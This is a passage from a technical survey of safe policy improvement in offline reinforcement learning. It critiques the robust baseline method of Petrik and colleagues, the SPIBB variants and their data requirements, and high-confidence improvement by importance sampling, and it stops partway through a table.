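The comparison is easy when the two policies share no uncertain transition, because the opponent can then choose transitions for each policy separately. But then no errors cancel between the policies, so the shared-model comparison gives the same answer as the usual test. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) compares policies with each model's own optimum instead of a baseline, and finding a violation of its loss limit is also NP-hard.

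### Treating the baseline's transitions as known

Petrik and colleagues avoid the hard problem by assuming that the model has no error in the transitions that follow the baseline's actions. The baseline then has the same return under every model in the set. Subtracting this constant return does not change which policy is best, so the problem becomes ordinary robust planning. Their approximate algorithm always makes this assumption, whether or not it is true.

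1. In every state, set the radius for the baseline's action to zero. Leave the radii for all other actions unchanged.
2. Find the policy with the highest robust value over this smaller set, and return it.

The algorithm now uses the nominal value of the baseline's actions and the worst-case value of all others. It therefore departs from the baseline only when another action looks better even in its worst case, and it falls back on the baseline in states where the other actions have little data.

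The smaller set almost never contains the true model, because the observed frequencies for the baseline's actions would have to be exactly right. If an action's true success rate were 0.7, 1,000 trials would produce exactly 700 successes only about 3% of the time, and the frequencies would have to match in every state. The RSVF algorithm also shrinks sets until they exclude the true model, but it chooses the remaining distributions to be pessimistic. Setting the error bounds to zero for the baseline's actions instead leaves the nominal estimate, which is about as likely to be too high as too low.

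The safety proof therefore does not cover the algorithm's output. In the public reviews of the paper by Petrik and colleagues, one reviewer asked whether the approximation could be arbitrarily worse than the exact solution. The simulation lemma gives no useful limit on the error in the promised improvement. Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the algorithm replaces the earlier radius of 0.117 with zero. Even when the original set contains the true model, the lemma's bound on that error is 10.5, which exceeds the highest possible return of 10.

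Petrik and colleagues offer two reasons for the assumption. The first is that the baseline often generated the data, so its transitions may be well estimated. This is reasonable for states the baseline visits often, but the algorithm also assumes zero error in states the baseline rarely reaches. If the data contain three trials of the baseline's action in such a state, all successful, the algorithm treats success as certain, and the new policy may go there far more often than the baseline did. The danger in that case is overestimating the baseline's action, whereas in a direct choice between that action and another, the danger is underestimating it.

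Their second reason is that errors in the transitions often affect both policies similarly, so they have little effect on the difference. The two-step example is such a case, and the approximate algorithm solves it correctly. But this is mainly an argument for comparing policies under a shared model. In a state where the new policy replaces the baseline's action, an error in the estimate for the replaced action affects only the baseline, so it does not cancel in the difference.

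*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), an earlier paper by the same researchers, made the weaker assumption that the company knows its baseline's true return, on the grounds that it often has enough data to measure it. This assumption fixes one number and leaves every radius in the uncertainty set unchanged when evaluating the new policy. The 2016 algorithm fixes the baseline's transitions in every state, which also removes the uncertainty from the new policy wherever it copies the baseline.

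Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call the zero-error assumption "very restrictive". If the baseline takes every action some of the time, as it did in all their experiments, the algorithm assumes zero error for every action and reduces to planning on the nominal model. Petrik and colleagues wrote the algorithm for baselines with one fixed action per state, so this objection applies to its extension to randomized baselines. Laroche and colleagues also object that the algorithm takes so much computation that its safety is hard to measure except on simple tasks, and that keeping a guarantee requires an extra conservative test, which failed every time in their experiments. They left the algorithm out of their benchmarks.

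### A switch that loses

A one-step choice shows how the zeros can cause a baseline loss. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure earns nothing. The company estimates that the baseline succeeds with probability 0.70 (range 0.65 to 0.75) and the alternative with probability 0.80 (range 0.72 to 0.88).

The two actions have separate probabilities, so under the worst shared model the alternative is at 0.72 and the baseline is at 0.75. The worst-case improvement is −0.03, so the full comparison keeps the baseline. The approximate algorithm fixes the baseline at 0.70, calculates an improvement of 0.72 − 0.70 = +0.02, and switches to the alternative.

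| True baseline | True alternative | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | gain of 0.10 |
| 0.66 | 0.72 | gain of 0.06 |
| 0.74 | 0.72 | loss of 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | loss of 0.03 |

All four pairs are inside the original ranges. In the third and fourth rows, the company collected its data and calculated its confidence bounds correctly, but it loses because the algorithm discarded the part of the range that contained the true values.

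The switch isn't reckless in this case. If the ranges are independent 95% confidence intervals, the estimated gain of 0.10 is about two standard errors. If the two actions were equally good, a gain that large would appear in about 2% of datasets. The full comparison is cautious because it assumes that both estimates are wrong in the harmful direction by the full margin at once.

But the algorithm does not make this calculation, and its result does not depend on how well the company knows its baseline. If the baseline's range were 0.50 to 0.90, still centered on 0.70, the algorithm would again calculate +0.02 and switch. Yet the full comparison would now give −0.18, and two equally good actions would produce the same apparent gain in about 18% of datasets.

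The exact criterion is easy to apply to one-step choices like this one. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) applies it to decisions where a hidden variable may have distorted the data, and proves that the best unrestricted rule keeps the baseline's decision whenever the range for the difference between the actions includes zero. Here that range runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so the rule keeps the baseline's decision.

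### The 2016 experiments

Petrik and colleagues compared their approximate algorithm with nominal planning, with robust planning followed by the usual test and, in the first of two domains, with a reward-adjusted method. The reward-adjusted method plans on the nominal model after subtracting γRmax/(1 − γ) times the radius from each reward. With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, a radius of only 0.1 subtracts 0.9 from the reward at every step, and the researchers found that the method can be extremely conservative. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, nevertheless took this method from the 2016 paper for their benchmark, in a version with an adjustable penalty, and did not include the zero-error algorithm.

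Neither domain tests what happens when the original error function is too small. Both use radii estimated from simulated data with no drift or hidden variable. The only false radii were the zeros that the approximate algorithm inserts.

The first domain is a grid with 12 columns and 3 rows that represents customers using a website. Columns stand for stages of the interaction and rows for characteristics such as satisfaction. Four actions move the customer left, right, up or down, and rewards range from −3 to 5 depending on the column. A sideways move fails with probability 0.9, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the row, and sends the customer to a random column when it fails. The baseline is the policy that would be optimal if rows did not matter.

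Petrik and colleagues varied the number of recorded transitions up to 3,000 and averaged the results over 40 runs. They plotted the results as curves on a scale from a 20% loss to a 40% gain over the baseline. With few samples, nominal planning could do much worse than the baseline, while the approximate algorithm improved on the baseline and did significantly better than the other methods. They conclude that the algorithm "reliably computes policies that are safe".

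This is a harder test of the zeros than the paper indicates. A uniformly random policy collected the data, so the baseline's action had no more data than the other three in the same state, and the first reason for the assumption did not apply. Spread evenly over the 144 state-action pairs, 3,000 samples give about 21 per pair. At δ = 0.05, the standard L1 formula would set the radius at about 1.8 out of a possible 2, but the algorithm set it to zero for the baseline's actions. The algorithm still did well, which suggests that ordinary sampling error in those actions did little harm in this problem. However, an average over 40 runs can be well above the baseline even if several runs fell below it, and the paper does not report how many did.

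In the second domain, a company buys and sells energy using a battery that wears out with use. The battery's physics are known, and only the price's movement among 10 levels is uncertain. To create a realistic baseline, Petrik and colleagues solved a simplified version with 3 price levels. Low prices appeared in the data more often than high ones, so the uncertainty varied considerably from state to state.

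The approximate algorithm did best in most cases, with roughly 1,000 to 5,500 samples and only 5 runs. Robust planning without a baseline did about as well as nominal planning. The differences may have been tiny, since the improvement axis is labeled in percent and runs only from −0.20 to 0.15.

Prices move in the same way whatever the company does with its battery, so an error in the price model affects every action equally. But the zeros, taken literally, make the algorithm treat the next price as known exactly if the company follows the baseline and as uncertain if it does anything else. This penalizes departures from the baseline, more heavily at rarely observed prices, which probably explains why the algorithm kept to the baseline where data were scarce.

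## Baseline bootstrapping with scarce data

The zero-error algorithm followed the baseline policy where data were scarce, but only as a side effect of its penalties. Laroche and colleagues built this behavior explicitly into their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). SPIBB doesn't search for a worst-case model, so it runs about as fast as ordinary planning.

### Counting visits and copying the baseline

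The user chooses a threshold N, and the algorithm then works as follows.

1. Count how often each action appears in each state in the data. Call a state-action pair rare if it has fewer than N visits.
2. In every state, give each rare action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
3. Give the rest of the probability to the well-sampled action with the highest value in the nominal model.
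4. Recompute the values under the new policy, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate one round of this with a single state and four actions.

| Action | Estimated value | Visits | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | too few | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | too few | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

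Action 4 has the highest estimated value, but SPIBB takes it no more often than the baseline did, because the estimate is based on too few visits. It keeps action 1, which has the lowest estimated value, for the same reason. The relaxed variant can lower a rare action's probability but never raise it, so it drops action 1. It has no safety guarantee, and a few unlucky visits can make it drop a good action. Even so, in most of the experiments it had higher returns than the standard version and was safer.

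The safety theorem covers the standard version. Let Vmax be the largest absolute value that a return can take, and let P̂ be the nominal model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return falls short of the baseline's by at most

ζ = 4Vmax/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N) · log( 2SA·2^S / δ ) ) − [ R(π, P̂) − R(π_B, P̂) ].

The square root is the L1 radius for a pair with N visits. It has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm compared with the earlier formula, and it covers errors in the estimated rewards as well as in the transitions. The bracket is the improvement that the nominal model predicts, and this improvement reduces the tolerance ζ.

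The proof groups each well-sampled action into a compound move with any rare actions, copied from the baseline, that follow it before the next well-sampled action. SPIBB's policy and the baseline both consist of these compound moves and differ only in how often they start each one. If the baseline collected the data, the records contain at least N examples of every compound move, and the true probabilities of its outcomes should lie within the L1 radius of the estimates. This is containment again, but only for moves that the data cover. When it holds, the nominal model's estimate of each policy's return is off by at most 2Vmax/(1 − γ) times the radius, and the bound doubles for the difference between two policies' returns.

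SPIBB's theorem generalizes an older one by Petrik and colleagues for planning on the nominal model. The older theorem depends on the largest radius, which would have been 2, the maximum possible, in all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. SPIBB's error depends instead on a threshold that the user can raise, though raising it makes SPIBB copy the baseline more often.

### Ten visits or thirty million

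Consider a problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05, a maximum return of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1. For planning on the nominal model with no copying at all, the older theorem gives a sufficient number of visits,

N = 8Vmax² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log( 2SA·2^S / δ ),

which comes to about 8.2 million for every state-action pair. SPIBB's own theorem has 32 in place of the 8. It therefore requires about 32.8 million visits, though only for the pairs where the new policy departs from the baseline. Laroche and colleagues suspect that their proof overstates the error by a factor of two. If they are right, the requirement drops back to 8.2 million.

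The experiments mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20. The table lists the theorem's results for this problem at several thresholds, excluding the predicted improvement.

| Threshold N | L1 radius | Tolerance ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.26 | 181 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 0.072 | 5.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0072 | 0.57 |
| 32,800,000 | 0.00125 | 0.10 |

At N = 10 the radius exceeds 2, so the set contains every possible model. The tolerance of 181 is also uninformative, because no two policies in this problem can differ by more than 2. The theorem's guarantee at N = 10 would therefore hold even for a policy chosen at random.

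Accounting for the predicted improvement still leaves the required number of visits large. In Laroche and colleagues' gridworld, the best policy earns only 0.2 more than the baseline. Even if the nominal model predicted that whole gain, a tolerance of 0.1 would require about 3.6 million visits.

Shrinking the set does not help, because at these sample sizes no set is both small enough to be useful and wide enough for the proof to guarantee coverage. Suppose a planner wants a tolerance of 0.1, which corresponds to a radius of 0.00125, and draws a ball of that radius around frequencies from ten visits. In the gridworld, a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. Ten visits can produce a frequency of 0.7 or 0.8 but never 0.75, so the nominal model is at an L1 distance of at least 0.1 from the true model, and the ball is certain to miss it.

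In practice, users of SPIBB set N by trial and error and ignore the radius. The other methods in the same benchmark were also tuned this way. In reward-adjusted planning, the penalty is a constant divided by the square root of the number of visits. Laroche and colleagues estimated that the theory requires a constant of 100, but the best value they found was 0.003. An importance-sampling method worked best with its confidence level set to 10%.

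This tuning takes the place of the missing guarantee, but the researchers could compare settings because they worked in simulation, where they could compute each policy's true return. A company with one dataset and no simulator cannot find out whether 5 or 20 is the right threshold without deploying the policies.

### The gridworld

In the 5 × 5 gridworld, the agent can move up, down, left or right. It starts in one corner and earns 1 point when it reaches the opposite corner. A move goes in the direction opposite the one chosen 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline earns a discounted return of 0.4, and the best policy earns 0.6.

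Laroche and colleagues used the baseline to generate datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, trained a policy on each dataset with every method, and computed the policy's true return. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported both the mean return and the average over the worst 1% of runs. The worst-1% average is a stricter test than the theorem, since a guarantee with δ = 0.05 permits a loss of any size in 5% of datasets.

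Nominal planning beat the baseline on average but fell well short of the best policy because it fairly often learned a catastrophic one. More data did not reliably help, because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contains state-action pairs with only one or two visits. The planner then treats a lucky outcome in those pairs as certain. SPIBB has to copy the baseline there.

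Robust planning did even worse than nominal planning, both on average and in the worst runs. Its policies kept the agent in the center of the grid instead of moving it toward the goal. The center had the most data, so the planner could predict with confidence that staying there would return zero. Data were scarce near the goal, and every approach to it looked dangerous under the worst model in the set. This is an extreme baseline loss, but it need not involve a bound failure, because a lower bound of about zero is easy to meet. With fewer than 50,000 trajectories, the usual safety test rejected the robust policy every time, so the results are reported without the test.

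Reward-adjusted planning tied with the relaxed variant of SPIBB for the highest mean return, but only within a narrow range of settings. At a constant of 0.004 or more, it avoided the goal as the robust planner did, and at 0.002 or less, it behaved like nominal planning. Even at 0.003, some runs on small datasets were catastrophic. The relaxed variant stayed above the baseline in its worst 1% of runs at every dataset size. The standard version did slightly worse and, at low thresholds, fell a little below the baseline on datasets of 10 trajectories. Raising the threshold N to 20 removed these losses, and the policies were still close to optimal on large datasets.

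The proof assumes that the baseline collected the data. To test how much this matters, the researchers repeated the experiment with data from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. Both versions of SPIBB still clearly beat the other methods, but neither was completely safe with a threshold of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. The standard version was now slightly ahead of the relaxed one. A sensible baseline takes good actions more often than bad ones, so a rare action in its data is usually a poor one, and dropping it on weak evidence tends to help. In random data, how often an action appears doesn't indicate how good it is.

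### Random problems and strong baselines

The same researchers then generated a new problem for each run, with 50 states, four actions and four possible next states for each state-action pair. They also varied the baseline's quality between 10% and 90% of the way from a uniformly random policy to the best one.

With a baseline at 10%, almost any change is an improvement. Nominal and reward-adjusted planning performed best here, even in the worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. With a baseline at 90%, only the SPIBB methods counted as safe in the worst 1% of runs, though Laroche and colleagues acknowledge losses of up to about half the distance between the baseline and the best policy. They call this a good result and point out that the theorem allows a loss within its tolerance.

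The loss was indeed small. The best policy earns about 0.6 in these problems, so half of the remaining distance is 0.03 points or less. But the theorem's bound is too loose to predict such a small loss, since its tolerance is about 236 with 50 states, N = 10 and δ = 0.05. The relaxed variant also became slightly unsafe against the strongest baselines when the threshold was very low, and a higher threshold fixed this.

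These experiments are good evidence that copying the baseline prevents the worst damage from sampling error. Like the earlier simulations, they did not test drift, and a visit count would be just as high if the environment had changed since the visits.

### Similarity in place of counts

In problems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so almost every count is zero or one. For these problems, Laroche and colleagues combined their method with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to estimate the value of each action from recorded transitions. A standard DQN's training target uses the value of the best-looking action in the next state. The combined method, SPIBB-DQN, replaces that value with the expected value under a policy that gives rare actions their baseline probabilities and the remaining probability to the best-looking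 well-sampled action.

The researchers replaced the count with a similarity score to decide which actions are rare in a given state. Each recorded transition with the same action adds 1 − d to the score, where d is the Euclidean distance between its starting state and the given state, or nothing if d is 1 or more. For example, four such transitions at distance 0.5 count as two visits.

SPIBB-DQN was tested on a simulated helicopter that has to land close to a target. The state consists of two coordinates and two velocities, and the nine actions are combinations of thrust. The final reward depends on where the helicopter leaves the area, and is −1 if it goes too fast. Each combination of threshold and dataset size had 300 training runs. The ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, and the mean of its worst 10% of runs was −1, the lowest score possible. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline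 on average with any threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of 8 or more.

No theorem covers the similarity score, because concentration inequalities apply to repeated draws from one distribution, and samples from merely similar states don't meet that condition. The score works well if nearby states respond alike to the same action, as in the helicopter task, where the same equations of motion and the same amount of noise apply everywhere inside the area. In a task with an obstacle, two states on either side of a wall could be very close and still lead to opposite results.

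### Soft bootstrapping and a false condition

SPIBB treats a pair with N − 1 visits as unknown and a pair with N visits as known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this cutoff with a budget. Their Soft-SPIBB algorithms may change the policy in any state s as long as

Σ over a of e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_B(a|s)| ≤ ε,

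where e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Leave out the constants and take e = 1/√n. If one action has 400 visits and another has 25, their errors are 0.05 and 0.2, so moving a share m of the probability from the first to the second costs 0.25m. A budget of 0.1 allows a shift of 40%. The faster of the two algorithms takes probability from the worst-looking action and gives it to the one that offers the most extra value per unit of error, until the budget runs out.

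Nadjahi and colleagues described the method as provably safe, and two later works repeated the claim. The proof assumed a condition that limited how much uncertainty could grow from one step to the next. For every state-action pair, the average error at the next pair, under the baseline policy and the true model, had to be at most κ times the error at the current pair, with κ below 1/γ.

The condition is needed because the error in an action's value combines the error at that state-action pair with the discounted errors at all later pairs. If the average error grows by a factor of at most κ per step while discounting shrinks it by γ, the total is at most 1/(1 − κγ) times the initial error. This bound requires κγ < 1, so with γ = 0.95 the average error can grow by at most about 5% per step.

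Scholl and colleagues showed that the condition fails in very simple problems. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to one of four final states with equal probability, and the data contain 100 visits to that state. If the visits divide evenly, each final state has 25. The error, again leaving out the common constants, is 1/√100 = 0.1 at the first state and 1/√25 = 0.2 at each final state. The average error doubles, but the condition allows it to grow by only 5%. An uneven division raises the average further, to about 0.27 if the final states have 70, 10, 10 and 10 visits.

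With n final states, the error grows by a factor of at least √n for any dataset that contains every state-action pair at least once. So for any discount factor, there is a problem in which the condition fails for every such dataset. Two final states are enough if γ is above 0.71. The error grows because visits to one state are divided among the states that follow it, so estimates for later states are usually less certain unless other routes also lead there. Scholl and colleagues also checked the condition on the random problems from the original experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied it everywhere.

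This refuted the proof but did not show that the algorithms were dangerous. In Nadjahi and colleagues' original tests on random problems, Soft-SPIBB had beaten SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Even in the worst 0.1% of runs, it fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was at the 90% level and the dataset had fewer than 20 trajectories. These results were encouraging, but they could not have exposed the error in the proof, because a method can work well for reasons unrelated to its theorem.

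### The corrected algorithm

Nadjahi and colleagues had presented a second result that did not need the false condition. It applies only to policies whose actions look at least as good as the baseline's in every state, and their algorithms did not ensure this after the first round of planning. Scholl and colleagues found a gap in this result's proof as well, which applied a concentration inequality for averages of independent quantities to values computed from the nominal model. They saw no way to justify that step.

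Their corrected algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, works with observed returns instead.

1. For each state-action pair, average the returns that followed its visits in the data. This estimates what the action is worth if the baseline takes over afterwards.
2. Compute the error bound e(s, a) = √( (2/n) · log( 2SA / δ ) ). The factor 2^S has gone, because the bound now concerns one number per pair instead of a whole distribution.
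3. Improve the policy on the nominal model within the budget ε, as before, but accept a change only if the new mix of actions has an average observed return at least as high as the baseline's mix in that state.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy loses at most ε·Gmax/(1 − γ) compared with the baseline, where Gmax bounds the size of any return. The proof writes the difference in performance between the two policies as a sum over the states that the new policy visits. In each state, step 3 ensures that the part based on observed returns is nonnegative, and the budget limits the error to ε·Gmax. Summing over the discounted steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

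This argument requires the true action values to lie within e(s, a)·Gmax of the observed averages. That condition replaces the requirement that the true model lie in an uncertainty set, since the argument uses no set of transition models. The returns behind each average must also be independent, which is a real restriction because returns counted from two nearby visits in one long trajectory share most of their rewards.

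Scholl and colleagues compared nine methods on the random problems and on Wet Chicken, a standard test in which a boater with five actions drifts toward a waterfall on a river of 25 squares. Rewards rise toward the edge, but going over it sends the boat back to the start. Methods that lower the value of uncertain actions had the highest mean returns. In the worst 1% of runs, methods that limit changes to the policy were mostly better, especially with little data. The corrected algorithm performed slightly worse than the uncorrected one. The best method in the SPIBB family was a relaxed variant with no proof, which counts only increases in an action's probability against its budget.

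For this comparison, the researchers tuned every method for performance. On Wet Chicken, the corrected algorithm performed best with ε = 1 and δ = 1. At those settings its theorem gives no useful guarantee, because it bounds the loss at 800 points on a scale from 0 to 80, and the bound holds with a probability of at least zero.

### How much data a meaningful bound needs

Scholl and colleagues reran Wet Chicken with settings that made the bounds meaningful. They accepted a loss of up to 8 points from a baseline that earns 29.5, which gives a floor of 21.5. This is a modest guarantee, since choosing actions uniformly at random earns 20.7 and the best possible policy earns 43.1.

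Scholl and colleagues excluded SPIBB before testing because they calculated that it would need 1,832,114 visits to a state-action pair before changing the policy there. The formula gives that figure for δ = 0.95 and about 2.07 million for the intended δ = 0.05. With either threshold, SPIBB would have returned the baseline unchanged on any dataset they considered reasonable.

That left two versions of the corrected algorithm and DUIPI, an older method that estimates the variance of each action's value and avoids actions where it is high. The two versions use different concentration inequalities to compute e(s, a). Hoeffding's inequality uses only the number of visits, while Maurer and Pontil's also uses the observed spread of the returns. The table gives the mean return of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

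| Steps in the data | Corrected algorithm, Hoeffding | Corrected algorithm, Maurer and Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, a million steps produced an improvement of only 2.6 points, because the budget limited how much probability the algorithm could move between actions. The baseline picks its preferred action 84% of the time and each of the others 4% of the time. In a state with an average share of the data, a non-preferred action would have about 1,600 visits, and with δ = 0.01 the algorithm could move only about 7% of the probability to it.

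All the bounds held in every run, although they only had to hold in 99% of runs, and Scholl and colleagues suspect that they are too loose. The table clearly shows this for the corrected algorithm, where even the worst runs end at least about 8 points above the floor.

DUIPI's floor is much closer to its results, and at 500,000 steps it certifies a large improvement over the baseline. However, DUIPI treats the action values as normally distributed, ignores correlations between them and estimates their variance with a linear formula. These approximations did no visible harm here, but in the earlier comparison, with settings tuned for performance, DUIPI had trouble estimating the variance on this same river, while it did well on the random problems.

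### Tighter bounds and pooled counts

Much of the data requirement comes from the factor 2^S. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes it by splitting each transition into a series of yes-or-no steps. The first step determines whether the process goes to state 1, the next, if it doesn't, whether it goes to state 2, and so on. The split doesn't change the policy's return, and it exists only in the proof, so SPIBB itself runs as before. The logarithm in the formula for N becomes log(8S²A²/δ), which grows far more slowly with the number of states.

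For the 25-state example, this lowers the requirement from 32.8 million visits to 18.3 million. The gain is larger in larger problems. With 100 states and δ = 0.1, the requirement falls from about 100 million visits to 21 million. A second version of the bound, which starts from a uniform prior over each probability, is tighter, but Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that even this version requires over 10 million visits per pair, which is infeasible in practice.

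They therefore tested their bounds in another way, by running SPIBB with a small threshold, computing the tolerance that its theorem gives, and finding the smaller threshold at which the new bounds give the same tolerance. In the gridworld, the tightest bound let SPIBB start improving on the baseline with about half as much data. This is a real gain in performance, but the proven guarantee is still the same uninformative tolerance, reached with fewer visits.

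Pooling visits can also provide more data for each estimate. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool visits when the user knows that several transitions share a probability, such as the chance of slipping on any square of an icy grid. Ten squares with 20 visits each then provide 200 samples for estimating that one probability. In two of their test problems, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than a hundred.

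With pooling, some runs in three of the test problems ended below the baseline. The losses were more severe than with ordinary SPIBB because one wrong estimate now affected many states at once. Engelen and colleagues reply that a higher threshold suppresses the effect and that every loss stayed within the tolerance. In the Taxi problem, however, that tolerance was about 2,895. With a threshold of 200 and a discount factor such as 0.95, the formula allows a loss larger than the widest possible gap between two policies, so no loss could have exceeded the tolerance. Pooling also assumes that the pooled states behave alike, which cannot be checked from the counts. If one square is icier than the rest, the pooled count still looks reassuring even though the estimate for that square is wrong, and more data from the other squares will not correct it.

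Recent work has extended the idea of staying close to a trusted policy to other settings. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) applies SPIBB's fallback to multiplayer games in which each player learns a response from shared records of play. The paper describes the result as no worse than the baseline "up to estimation error", but that error is the main problem when data are scarce. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove improvement results for agents that keep collecting data while they learn a model of their environment, provided that each update stays within a set neighborhood of the current policy. Their algorithm matched or exceeded strong existing methods on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. Collecting new data removes much of the scarcity, but a company with only old records cannot use this approach.

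A policy that copies the baseline is also only as safe as the baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SPIBB does not guarantee a minimum level of safety, such as a minimum probability of never entering a dangerous state. They add a shield that removes actions before SPIBB plans. To construct it, they use the data to build an interval for each transition probability, wide enough that all the intervals together contain the true model with a stated probability. They then compute each action's worst-case probability of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one, and remove the action if that probability is too low. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases. It also raised average and worst-case returns, most clearly when data were scarce.

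The shield reintroduces an explicit uncertainty set, and with it the same need for data. For a problem with 400 possible transitions and an error probability of 0.05, ten visits give an interval of ±0.70 around the estimate. Some of the benefit at small sample sizes probably comes from two lists the user must supply in advance, one of the unsafe states and one of every transition that can occur. If the second list omits a real transition into an unsafe state, every model in the set gives that transition a probability of zero, and no number of visits to other transitions will widen the intervals to include it.

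## High-confidence improvement from logged episodes

Robust planning and baseline bootstrapping estimate transition probabilities, so they need more data as the number of states and actions grows. A company that only wants to know whether one particular policy beats its baseline can skip the model and estimate that policy's return directly from old episodes, which are complete runs such as all of one customer's visits to a website. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds a method on this idea. The user chooses a floor, usually the baseline's return, and a risk δ, and the method outputs a policy whose return is below the floor with probability at most δ.

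### Splitting the log

1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the search set to find one candidate policy. The search looks for a high estimated return among policies that seem likely to pass the test.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return from the test set.
4. Deploy the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the floor. Otherwise report that there is no solution, and keep the baseline.

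The company splits the episodes because each additional policy tested on the same episodes adds another chance of a mistake. If it tested two bad candidates and deployed whichever passed, the risk could be as high as 2δ, and a search may go through thousands of candidates. Because the company chooses one candidate before looking at the test set, it needs a bound only for that candidate, whereas robust planning needs a bound that holds for every policy at once.

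With few episodes, the search tends to find a candidate that does very well on the search set and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this overfitting by searching only among mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. They choose the proportion by cross-validation within the search set. In an equal mixture, an action that the baseline takes 40% of the time can be taken between 20% and 70% of the time.

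The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure deploys a bad policy, but a large share of the policies it deploys can still be bad. Suppose 1,000 companies use the method with δ = 0.05, and the search gives 900 of them a candidate slightly worse than the baseline. Up to about 45 of these may pass the safety test. If 45 do, and 50 of the 100 good candidates also pass, nearly half of the newly deployed policies are bad, although fewer than 5% of the companies deploy one.

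### One importance weight

The method reweights the logged episodes by importance sampling, which gives more weight to those that the candidate policy is more likely to produce than the baseline policy.

Suppose the baseline chooses *old* 80% of the time and *new* 20% of the time, and the candidate does the reverse. One logged episode contains the choices *new*, *new*, *old* and has a return of 0.6, on a scale where all returns lie between 0 and 1. Its importance weight is

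(0.8/0.2) · (0.8/0.2) · (0.2/0.8) = 4 · 4 · 0.25 = 4

and its weighted return is 4 · 0.6 = 2.4. No real episode could return 2.4, but the average of the weighted returns is correct in expectation. Write p_b(h) and p_c(h) for the probabilities of an episode h under the baseline and the candidate, and R(h) for its return. The expected weighted return is

Σ p_b(h) · R(h) · p_c(h)/p_b(h) = Σ p_c(h) · R(h)

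which is the candidate's expected return.

Each episode's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and the company never has to estimate them. The confidence bound therefore covers a single number, the candidate's expected return, rather than a set of models.

The cancellation also removes one kind of misspecification, because it doesn't require the next state to depend only on the current one. Even if *new* works less well with each consecutive play, the weighted average is still correct as long as each run of plays falls within one episode.

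The drawback is variance. An episode with three *new* choices gets a weight of 64. Such episodes make up 0.8% of the baseline's episodes and would make up 51% of the candidate's. A log of 100 episodes has a 45% chance of containing none of them, in which case it has no examples of about half the episodes the candidate would produce. With 20 choices per episode, the largest possible weight is about a trillion.

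### Three lower bounds

Standard concentration inequalities give loose bounds on importance-weighted returns because they depend on the largest value that could occur. The companion paper *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) shows this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 100,000 episodes, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. As a result, Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on the expected return, although returns in this problem cannot be negative.

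The researchers' own inequality replaces every weighted return above a cutoff c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average is also a lower bound on the candidate's return. If the reduced returns from n episodes have mean m and variance s², the bound is

m − √( 2s² · log(2/δ) / n ) − 7c · log(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) ).

A smaller cutoff c shrinks the last term but also lowers m. The method picks c using a separate twentieth of the data, because the proof requires that c not depend on the episodes used in the bound. For Mountain Car, the best cutoff was about 100, which gave a bound of 0.154, compared with 0.055 for the best of the older inequalities.

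Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate bounds. Student's t-test treats the average weighted return as normally distributed. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the observed weighted returns, with replacement, and takes the bound from the lower end of their averages, correcting for skew. To compare error rates, they computed 95% bounds in 100,000 trials, using between 20 and 2,000 samples from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns.

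| Bound | Extra assumption | Coverage | How often the bound was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
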